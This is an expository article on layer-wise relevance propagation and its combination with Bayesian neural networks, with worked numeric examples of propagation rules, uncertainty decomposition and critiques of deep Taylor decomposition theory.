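# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its combination with Bayesian deep learning

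## What a relevance score and a Bayesian network are

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single decisions of a neural network. It takes one input, such as a photograph, and one of the network's output scores, such as the score for "castle", and passes that score back through the layers until every pixel holds a share of it. These shares are relevance scores, and a heatmap shows them as colours over the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed the method for image classifiers in July 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The paper covers both neural networks and an older family of models that classify an image by statistics of its small patches.

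A Bayesian neural network is a probability distribution over networks. Many settings of a network's weights may fit the training data about equally well. Ordinary training keeps one setting, while the Bayesian approach keeps the whole range and gives more probability to the settings that the data support better. LRP can therefore produce many heatmaps for one photograph, one for each network. Bykov, Müller and colleagues combined LRP with Bayesian networks in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (June 2020) and wrote that they knew of no earlier work measuring the uncertainty in explanations of neural networks.

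### From the input to a logit

In a feed-forward network, numbers enter at one end and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below. The units that do this are neurons. Neuron $j$ takes the output $x_i$ of each neuron $i$ beneath it, multiplies it by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products together with a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies a non-linear function $g$ to the sum:

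$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j).$$

A common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $g(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output follows one linear formula as long as the same neurons stay active, and the formula changes when a neuron switches on or off.

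The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ into probabilities $p_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$, so logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Explanations usually concern the logit rather than the probability. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret the logit as the amount of evidence for or against a class.

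### Dividing one prediction among its features

An attribution method gives each of an input's $d$ features a score for its part in one prediction, so the result is a list of $d$ numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that this is narrower than an explanation in the everyday sense, which might also be a similar example or a rule. The paper also separates attribution from causal analysis, which studies how a prediction would change if somebody intervened on a feature. Most attribution methods can show this only under extra assumptions about how the data arose. A high score on one region of an X-ray therefore describes how the network computed its prediction, and may have little to do with the disease.

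Bach and colleagues set the goal down as

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d,$$

where $R_d$ is the relevance of feature $d$. A positive $R_d$ counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. In their set-up an output of zero marks the point at which the classifier is undecided, so the scores account for the distance between the actual output and indecision.

The output of a linear model is easy to divide into relevance scores. If $f(x) = \sum_d w_d x_d$, then the products $R_d = w_d x_d$ add up to the output exactly. Take three features with values 4, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −2 and 1. The relevances are 2, −2 and 3, and the output is 3. The second feature has the largest absolute weight, but the third contributes most, because a contribution depends on the feature's value as well as its weight. If the model also has a bias, it can be split equally among the features, as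 Bach and colleagues do.

Scores can add up to the right total without being sensible. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each feature's share of the output depends only on the absolute value of its product. In the example above, the scores would be 0.86, 0.86 and 1.29. They still sum to 3, but the second feature appears to support an output that it lowered.

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* that LRP and several competing methods all reduce to weight times input for a linear model without a bias, provided that the methods that need a reference point use zero. The methods differ in how they handle nonlinearity.

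Relevance scores can mislead even for a linear model. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, consider data in which one feature holds a signal plus some disturbance and another holds the disturbance alone. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, with weights 1 and −1. Suppose the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 3. The features are then 4 and 3, the output is 1, and weight times input gives relevances of 4 and −3. With a disturbance of 30, the relevances become 31 and −30, although the output is still 1. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that LRP, among other methods, fails to give the theoretically correct explanation of a linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the example and calls the second feature a suppressor. The model does use the second feature,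 so −3 is a fair account of the computation, but it is a poor guide to where the signal is in the data, which is often what people want to learn from a heatmap.

### Why the simple rule fails in a deep network

A deep network has no single weight for each input feature. The nearest substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weight. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes how a network can saturate, which leaves an important feature with a tiny gradient. For example, a network with one ReLU can compute $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the feature a score of zero, even though the feature alone raised the output to 1.

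Behind this lies a more general point that Bach and colleagues make. The gradient at an input describes small changes around that input, and it has no direct relation to the value of the output there. One could instead choose a reference input $\tilde{x}$ at which the output is zero, and explain the difference between the two with a linear approximation:

$$R_i = [\nabla f(\tilde{x})]_i \,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

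A single linear approximation works for models with limited non-linearity. Samek and colleagues explain why it becomes unreliable in deep ones. Some neurons respond to only a few inputs and others to nearly all, and no single linear approximation captures both effects. Gradients also become erratic with depth. When Samek and colleagues ran the image network VGG-16 on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. A good reference input is also hard to find. With 50,176 pixels to adjust, tiny changes can add up to a large drop in the output, and the resulting reference looks the same as the original image.

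LRP divides relevance one layer at a time instead of treating the network as one complicated function. To do this, it uses the products $x_i w_{ij}$ inside each neuron, which are still available much as in a linear model, and it aims to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer (conservation). LRP needs no reference input, but it still requires choosing a rule for dividing the relevance. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and LRP's assumptions are in this rule.

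### From one network to a distribution over networks

Everything so far takes the weights as given. Write $W$ for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for its training data. As Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe it, standard training looks for the single most probable $W$. A Bayesian neural network works with the posterior, the probability distribution over weights after taking the data into account:

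$$p(W \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)\, p(W)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid W')\, p(W')\, dW'}.$$

The prior $p(W)$ expresses how plausible each setting of the weights was before any data came in. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)$ measures how well a network with those weights accounts for the training labels. The integral in the denominator sums the product of the prior and the likelihood over every possible setting, so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice people draw sample networks from an approximation to the posterior.

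To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages over the networks:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid f_W(x))\, p(W \mid \mathcal{D})\, dW.$$

This predictive average multiplies the probability that each network assigns to $y$ by the posterior probability of that network, then adds up the results. With a few posterior samples, it is a plain mean. For example, if three sampled networks give "cancer" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the prediction is 0.6. An ordinary trained network corresponds to a posterior with all its probability on one point. It might also output 0.6, but you couldn't tell from that number whether other networks that fit the data would have output 0.59 or 0.3. Bykov and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper against treating an ordinary network's softmax scores as actual probabilities.

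### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data or from overlapping classes, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best estimate and be very unsure of it for lack of data. In the first case, the uncertainty about rain is aleatoric. In the second, the doubt about the 20% figure is epistemic. According to *JUCAL* (2026), somebody who knew the true probability of each label for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several labels remained possible.

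Given a posterior, one can quantify both. The usual formula uses entropy, $H$, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Entropy is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain outcome.

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{W}\, H\big[p(y \mid f_W(x))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; W \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

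The aleatoric term is the entropy of a single network's prediction, averaged over the posterior, which $\mathbb{E}_W$ denotes. The epistemic term is the rest of the total entropy, and it grows as the networks disagree more. Suppose there are two classes and the posterior consists of two equally probable networks. If both networks give a class a probability of 0.5, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 1 and the other 0, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic because each network is certain of its prediction.

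The common textbook claim that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't hold as a definition. Young (2026) proves this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All training inputs are of type 0, and their labels are coin flips. A hidden bit, unrelated to those flips, fixes the label of every type 1 input. Predicting a type 1 label therefore involves one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the formula above. A million more type 0 inputs would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single labelled type 1 input would remove it, so the effect of new data depends on where they come from. Aleatoric uncertainty isn't entirely fixed either, since measuring an additional feature can make apparent noise predictable, as *JUCAL* notes.

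Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. They show that the epistemic term in the formula only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. For heatmaps, the safest reading is that the spread across posterior samples measures how far the sampled networks disagree, not whether more data would settle the disagreement.

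### Uncertain explanations and explanations of uncertainty

Combining attribution with uncertainty raises two similar-sounding questions. The first is how uncertain an explanation is, for example whether a pixel would still have positive relevance in another network that fits the data equally well. The second is what explains an uncertain prediction, for example which pixels make such networks disagree about the class. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) treats these as separate problems, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty attributions" only for answers to the second.

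LRP returns the same heatmap whenever the weights, the input and the settings are the same, whereas some attribution methods use random sampling and return different scores each time, even for a fixed network. With the input and settings fixed, uncertainty in an LRP heatmap therefore comes only from differences between networks, and the posterior over weights directly gives a distribution over heatmaps. Bykov and colleagues used this approach in 2020.

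Uncertainty about a prediction can differ from uncertainty about its explanation. Suppose two networks both output 4 for an input with two features, but one assigns the features relevances of 3 and 1, and the other assigns them 1 and 3. The networks agree on the prediction but disagree about which feature mattered more. If instead all networks give an ambiguous image the same 50% for the same reasons, the prediction is uncertain but the explanation is stable.

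A feature that makes a prediction uncertain can also support that prediction. Schiller and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates house prices and relies heavily on size. For a house far larger than any in the training data, size is still an important reason for the estimate, but it also makes the estimate uncertain. A heatmap of the price and a heatmap of the uncertainty would both highlight size, with different meanings.

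The two questions do share some mathematics. Bley and colleagues measure a prediction's uncertainty by its variance across several networks, and they explain that variance by how relevance scores vary individually and together. Under certain conditions, which LRP can meet, the variance of a feature's relevance is also that feature's own contribution to the variance of the prediction. Pairs of features also contribute. Across the two networks above, each feature's relevance has a variance of 1, but the output has a variance of 0. The pair contributes the remaining −2, because one score rises exactly when the other falls.

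## How relevance is passed back from the output to the input

LRP divides a network's output among the input features, and the division can differ between two networks with the same output. It starts at the output neuron, whose relevance equals the score to be explained, and works down one layer at a time. Each neuron sends a portion of its relevance to every neuron that feeds it. Bach and colleagues call these portions messages. The message from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the layer below is $R_{i \leftarrow j}$.

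### Two constraints on the messages

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that the messages have to satisfy:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The equation on the left says that neuron $j$ gives away exactly the relevance it holds. The one on the right says that the relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the messages it receives. Now add up all the messages between two neighbouring layers. Grouped by sender, they come to the total relevance of the upper layer, and grouped by receiver, to that of the lower layer. The two totals must be equal, and the same holds for every pair of layers down to the input:

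$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_d R_d.$$

This property, called conservation, leaves open which neurons should receive the relevance. Bach and colleagues stress that their definition is not an algorithm, and that algorithms with different results can satisfy it.

Some of these algorithms are useless. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) mentions one that gives every pixel an equal share of the output and another that gives the whole output to the first pixel. Both conserve relevance for every image but ignore what the network computed. The flaw in the earlier counterexample with absolute values is harder to spot, because its scores depend on the weights and the input, but no feature can count against a positive decision. Conservation is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic, but not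 evidence that a heatmap is right.

Bach and colleagues suggest narrowing the choice of messages with an ordering constraint. If one input contributes more than another to a neuron with positive relevance, it should receive at least as large a message. This constraint still does not determine the exact values.

### The basic rule, LRP-0

During prediction, neuron $i$ contributes $x_i w_{ij}$ to the sum inside neuron $j$. The most direct rule sends relevance back in the same proportions:

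$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j.$$

This rule is usually called LRP-0. The non-linear function $g$ does not appear in the formula. It matters only through the neuron's output, which affects how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above. If a contribution has the opposite sign to the sum $z_j$, its message has the opposite sign to $R_j$.

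A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

At $x = (1, 2)$ the hidden neurons have the values $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is $y = 4 - 2 = 2$. The output neuron starts with a relevance of 2. The hidden neurons contribute 4 and −2 to the output, which add up to 2, so $h_1$ receives $\tfrac{4}{2} \cdot 2 = 4$ and $h_2$ receives $\tfrac{-2}{2} \cdot 2 = -2$.

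In $h_1$, both inputs contribute 2 to a sum of 4, so each receives half of $h_1$'s relevance. In $h_2$, the inputs contribute 3 and −2, which sum to 1, so the messages are $\tfrac{3}{1} \cdot (-2) = -6$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{-2}{1} \cdot (-2) = 4$ to $x_2$.

| | Message from $h_1$ | Message from $h_2$ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | −6 | −4 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 4 | −2 | 2 |

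Each column adds up to the relevance of a hidden neuron and each row to the relevance of an input. The input $x_2$ supports the output by raising $h_1$ and by lowering $h_2$, a neuron that counts against the output. The input $x_1$ raises both hidden neurons, but its effect through $h_2$ is stronger, so its relevance is negative.

Conservation does not limit the size of individual scores. Here their absolute values add up to 10, for an output of 2. This happens because the contributions 3 and −2 largely cancel inside $h_2$, so each message is larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided.

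### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network

Write $v_j$ for the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to the output. The relevance of an input, summed over the active hidden neurons, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{h_j} \cdot \frac{h_j v_j}{y} \cdot y = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} v_j.$$

Both $h_j$ and $y$ cancel, leaving the input times a sum of products of weights. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient of the output. In the example, the gradient is $2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot (-2) = -4$ for $x_1$ and $1 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot (-2) = 3$ for $x_2$. Multiplying by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives −4 and 6 again.

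Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that the same cancellation holds through any number of layers. It still holds when a ReLU is switched off, because the ReLU's relevance and gradient are both zero. The proof requires that the denominators include the biases, as in the formula above, and that the starting relevance is the logit, before any softmax or sigmoid.

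With other activation functions, the two methods give different results. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the rule is equivalent to the chain rule with the slope $g'(z)$ at each neuron replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For the hyperbolic tangent at $z = 2$, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio about 0.48, so LRP-0 passes back nearly seven times as much as the gradient would. If $g(0)$ is not zero, as with the sigmoid function, the ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes how such a ratio makes the relevance scores explode and LRP-0 unusable.

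Because LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, it shares the gradient's faults, such as giving the input a score of zero in the saturated example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar failure in a network that reads DNA sequences of 200 letters. A sequence belongs to the positive class only if it contains both GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed the GATA pattern, while their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron with its value for a reference input, picked out both. They show this in plots of the scores but do not count how often it happens.

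### How biases absorb relevance

The two-input network has no biases, which is why its scores add up to exactly 2. With a bias, the messages leaving a neuron add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

If $h_1$ had a bias of 1, its value and relevance would both be 5, and the output would be 3. The inputs would still receive 2 each from $h_1$, and the remaining 1 would stay with the bias. The input relevances would still be −4 and 6, which add up to 2 rather than the output of 3. A negative bias has the reverse effect. With a bias of −1, the relevance of $h_1$ would be 3, but its inputs would receive a total of 4 from it. In the saturated example above, the entire output of 1 stays with the bias of the output neuron.

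Spreading the bias's share over the neuron's inputs, as in the linear case, restores the total. But part of each score is then unrelated to the input's own contribution, and the scores no longer equal gradient times input.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the relevances add up to the logit exactly only if all biases are zero. A programmer can therefore test the code by setting the biases to zero and checking the sum. With the biases in place, an incorrect sum may be due to them rather than to a bug.

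### Coding the backward pass

Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, an online guide to programming LRP, breaks the rule for one layer into four steps:

1. Run the layer forward: $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by this sum: $s_j = R_j / z_j$.
3. Send the results back through the weights: $c_i = \sum_j w_{ij} s_j$.
4. Multiply by the layer's input: $R_i = x_i c_i$.

For the lower layer of the two-input network, the sums are $z = (4, 1)$ and the relevances are 4 and −2. Dividing the relevances by the sums gives $s = (1, -2)$. Sending $s$ back through the weights gives $c = (-4, 3)$, which is the gradient from before. Multiplying $c$ by the input gives input relevances of −4 and 6.

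In a fully connected layer, step 3 is a single matrix product. It is harder to write out for a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The tutorial uses automatic differentiation, which libraries such as PyTorch provide to compute gradients for training. The program computes $\sum_j z_j s_j$ and then takes its gradient with respect to the layer's input. This gradient is exactly $c$ if the program treats $s_j$ as a constant. Otherwise the gradient would be zero, because $z_j s_j$ equals $R_j$, which is a fixed number.

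Montavon applies the procedure to VGG-16 and a photograph of a castle. The network's highest logit is 11.03 for "castle", followed by 9.52 for "church". The backward pass starts with 11.03 at the "castle" neuron and zero at the other 999. ReLU layers pass relevance on unchanged, and the program treats max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region, as average-pooling layers. In the resulting heatmap, the outline of the castle is positive, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left are negative. The program changes the propagation rule with depth instead of using LRP-0 throughout, and it uses a separate rule for the pixel layer.

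It is also possible to do without the layer-by-layer loop. Arras and colleagues prove that one ordinary backward pass is enough if the program replaces each activation function with

$$\hat{g}(z) = z \cdot \left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{constant}}.$$

$\hat{g}$ has the same value as $g$, so the prediction does not change. But since the software treats the bracket as a constant, the gradient of $\hat{g}$ is the ratio $g(z)/z$ that LRP needs. Multiplying the final gradient by the input gives the relevance scores. A plain ReLU network needs no replacement. The gradient version also avoids dividing relevance by $z_j$. The explicit version usually adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, which distorts the scores slightly.

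The approach is now in practical use. The documentation of LXT, a library for applying LRP to transformers, derives it for the SiLU activation function in *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it for forecasting models because it is simple and needs only one backward pass.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Sending relevance back in proportion to the contributions is plausible, but other rules also conserve relevance. Montavon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that rules had been chosen mainly heuristically, and proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical foundation.

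The idea builds on the linear approximation around a reference input from the previous section, but it uses a separate reference input for each neuron instead of one for the whole network. Take an active ReLU neuron with output $h(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which this sum is zero. Subtracting the two sums gives

$$h(x) = \sum_i w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

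Each term is the share of one input. The formula is exact for a single neuron, because the neuron is linear all the way down to the point where it switches off. However, a neuron with several inputs has infinitely many root points, and each choice can produce a different division. For $h_2$ in the two-input network, which has an output of 1 at $x = (1, 2)$, three possible choices are:

| Root point for $h_2$ | How to reach it | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
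|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | shrink both inputs to zero | 3 | −2 |
| (0.7, 2.1) | take the shortest path | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0.67, 2) | reduce only the input with a positive weight | 1 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 1. The origin gives the proportions of LRP-0. Montavon and colleagues choose between root points according to which inputs are possible. For inputs that can be any real numbers, they take the nearest root, which leads to the $w^2$-rule. For inputs that come from a ReLU layer and cannot be negative, they search only among non-negative points, which leads to the $z^+$-rule.

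They also require every relevance score to be zero or positive. LRP-0 does not meet this requirement, and the theory does not cover the two-input network, because $h_2$ has a relevance of −2.

Dividing a hidden neuron's relevance requires knowing how it depends on the layer below, which is difficult in a deep network because the relevance also depends on all the layers above. Montavon and colleagues assume that the relevance is roughly the neuron's activation times a positive factor, which they treat as constant. The formula for a single neuron then applies at every layer.

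Deep Taylor decomposition was tested on images showing two handwritten digits side by side. The network was trained to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 if not, with a digit from 4 to 9 as a distractor. A linear approximation of the whole network around its nearest root lost much of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition conserved all of it. This confirms the mathematics, but a heatmap that gives every pixel an equal share would also conserve all the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but so did the simpler methods in the comparison.

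### Objections to the theory

In 2020, Samek and colleagues described LRP's rules for ReLU networks as theoretically justifiable. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined the justification in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and concluded that it fails.

A linear approximation of a ReLU network is exact only within one linear region, a set of inputs over which the gradient stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf therefore argue that a root point has to lie in the same region as the input it helps to explain. Applying the approximation layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions, and the propagation rules don't ensure that the root points stay inside them. Montavon and colleagues had required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root. Sixt and Landgraf reply that with a bias of −1, a neuron is inactive at the origin and has zero gradient there, so the origin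 lies in a different region from any input that activates the neuron.

Sixt and Landgraf measured the problem in an untrained network with random weights and three layers of ten neurons. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the root points implied by several rules and compared the gradients there with the gradients at the inputs. The theory requires all of them to match, but only 38.7% did for LRP-γ, a common rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the original input, so moving to the root point had not reduced it. A small untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but this experiment does not show how large the errors are in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect them to be worse, since the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

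Suppose, then, that somebody does choose every root point from the correct region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the theory still faces a dilemma. If the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the whole decomposition collapses to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. With a root at zero that has no relevance of its own, this is gradient times input, although the purpose of the theory was to find something more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, their rate of movement enters the formula at the next layer down. The theory places no limit on that rate, so a suitable choice can produce any heatmap at all. In the words of Sixt and Landgraf, "A theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient."

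This argument concerns the theory and does not make LRP's rules themselves arbitrary. Each rule still returns one definite heatmap, and LRP-0 is still exactly gradient times input. But the argument leaves us without a reason to trust the other rules before testing them. Deep Taylor decomposition can still describe what a rule compares the input with, as in the table for $h_2$, but it cannot show that this is the right comparison.

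Sixt and Landgraf also tested the $z^+$-rule, which the theory recommends. They trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, with an accuracy of 93.47%, and compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer and for a different question. The heatmaps changed with the question but not visibly with the answer, even though an earlier study had found that the rule highlights the right objects in this task. This happens because the $z^+$-rule multiplies one matrix of non-negative numbers per layer. After several layers, the result has nearly the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its overall scale varies. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes that difference too. Retraining the top layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would therefore leave the heatmap the same. LRP-0 does not have this defect, because its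 matrices keep their negative entries and each answer's logit has its own gradient.

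## Choosing the output to explain and the propagation rules

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 has the same faults as the gradient, and the $z^+$-rule gives nearly the same heatmap for every output if every layer uses it. Most users therefore use other rules or combine several. They must first choose which number the backward pass starts from.

### A logit, a difference or a probability

The backward pass usually starts from the logit of the predicted class. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest starting from another class if the prediction is wrong, or to see what evidence supports an alternative. The other class need not be likely. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, explained the class "bookshop" for a photograph where it scored only 0.008, and the heatmap still highlighted shelves and books. Software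 usually rescales the colours of each heatmap, so bright colours don't mean the class was likely.

A logit heatmap can also include evidence that made no difference to the decision. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits:

$$\log \frac{p_c}{p_k} = f_c - f_k.$$

Adding 10 to every logit does not change the probabilities, but it adds 10 to the relevance that a logit's heatmap distributes. For Montavon's castle photograph, the logits were 11.03 for "castle" and 9.52 for "church". A heatmap of the "castle" logit distributes 11.03 and shows what supported "castle", while a heatmap of the difference between the two logits distributes 1.51 and shows what favoured "castle" over "church". A stone wall with the same positive relevance for both classes appears in the first heatmap but not in the second.

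To explain the difference $f_c - f_k$ between two class scores, propagation starts with relevance $f_c$ at neuron $c$ and $-f_k$ at neuron $k$. In all the rules below, the proportions in which a neuron divides its relevance depend on the weights and activations but not on the amount of relevance, so the result is exactly the heatmap for class $c$ minus the heatmap for class $k$.

Starting from a probability raises a different problem, because the probability barely grows once the logits are far apart. Bach and colleagues subtract 0.5 from it, so that zero again means that both classes are equally likely. With logits of 2 and 0, the probability is 0.88, which leaves 0.38 to distribute. With logits of 10 and 0, it leaves almost 0.5, although the difference between the logits is five times as large. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) instead start from the gradient of the softmax function, in a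 variant called Softmax-Gradient LRP. This gradient is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ for the explained class and $-p_c\,p_k$ for every other class $k$, so more likely competitors get larger negative values. The heatmap therefore contrasts the explained class with its competitors, but because the starting values add up to zero, its total no longer indicates how probable the class was.

### Three ways to tame LRP-0

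The two-input network shows why LRP-0 needs changing. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the neuron $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ switches off. The output barely changes, from 4.97 to 5.01, but the LRP-0 relevance of $x_1$ jumps from −4 to 2. Just before the switch, $h_2$ has a relevance of only −0.02. LRP-0 divides this by the sum of the input contributions, 0.01, and multiplies it by the contribution of $x_1$, 3, so $x_1$ receives −6 from $h_2$.

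Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove that LRP-0 can jump in this way wherever a ReLU switches. They also added noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to the inputs of VGG-16. The LRP-0 heatmap changed by 1.5%, while the heatmaps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) enlarges the denominator:

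$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

A tiny ε only prevents division by zero. A larger ε also absorbs relevance, especially in neurons whose contributions are weak or cancel each other. With ε = 1 at $x = (1, 2)$, the output neuron passes on two thirds of its relevance, $h_1$ passes on four fifths, and $h_2$ passes on half. The input relevances are −0.93 and 2.40, which add up to 1.47 instead of 2. The effect of a given ε depends on the size of the sums in the layer, so Montavon sets ε as a fraction of the sums' typical size.

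The gamma rule (LRP-γ) strengthens positive weights. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$, the messages are

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j.$$

Any bias enters the sum in the same way. With γ = 1, every positive weight is doubled. Inside $h_2$, the contributions 3 and −2 become 6 and −2, so they no longer nearly cancel. The input relevances are 0.33 and 1.67. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, makes heatmaps more robust. A larger γ also brings them closer in practice to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features.

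The alpha-beta rule (LRP-αβ) divides positive and negative contributions separately. Write $z_{ij}^+$ for the positive part of $x_i w_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}^-$ for the negative part. Then

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

The user chooses how much weight negative contributions get. With α = 1 and β = 0 they get none, and for non-negative inputs the rule is the same as the $z^+$-rule, which the gamma rule also approaches as γ grows. In the example, all the relevance goes to $h_1$ and is then divided equally, so each input receives 1.

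### Why the first input changes sign

The relevance of $x_1$ is the sum of a positive message from $h_1$ and a negative one from $h_2$:

| Rule | $x_1$ from $h_1$ | $x_1$ from $h_2$ | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −6 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 1.07 | −2 | −0.93 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.33 | −1 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

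The message from $h_1$ changes little between the rules, but the one from $h_2$ goes from −6 to 0. The choice of rule therefore determines how much the opposing path through $h_2$ counts. With the gamma rule, the relevance of $x_1$ changes sign at γ = 2/3. It would be −1.19 at γ = 0.25, a value that Montavon uses.

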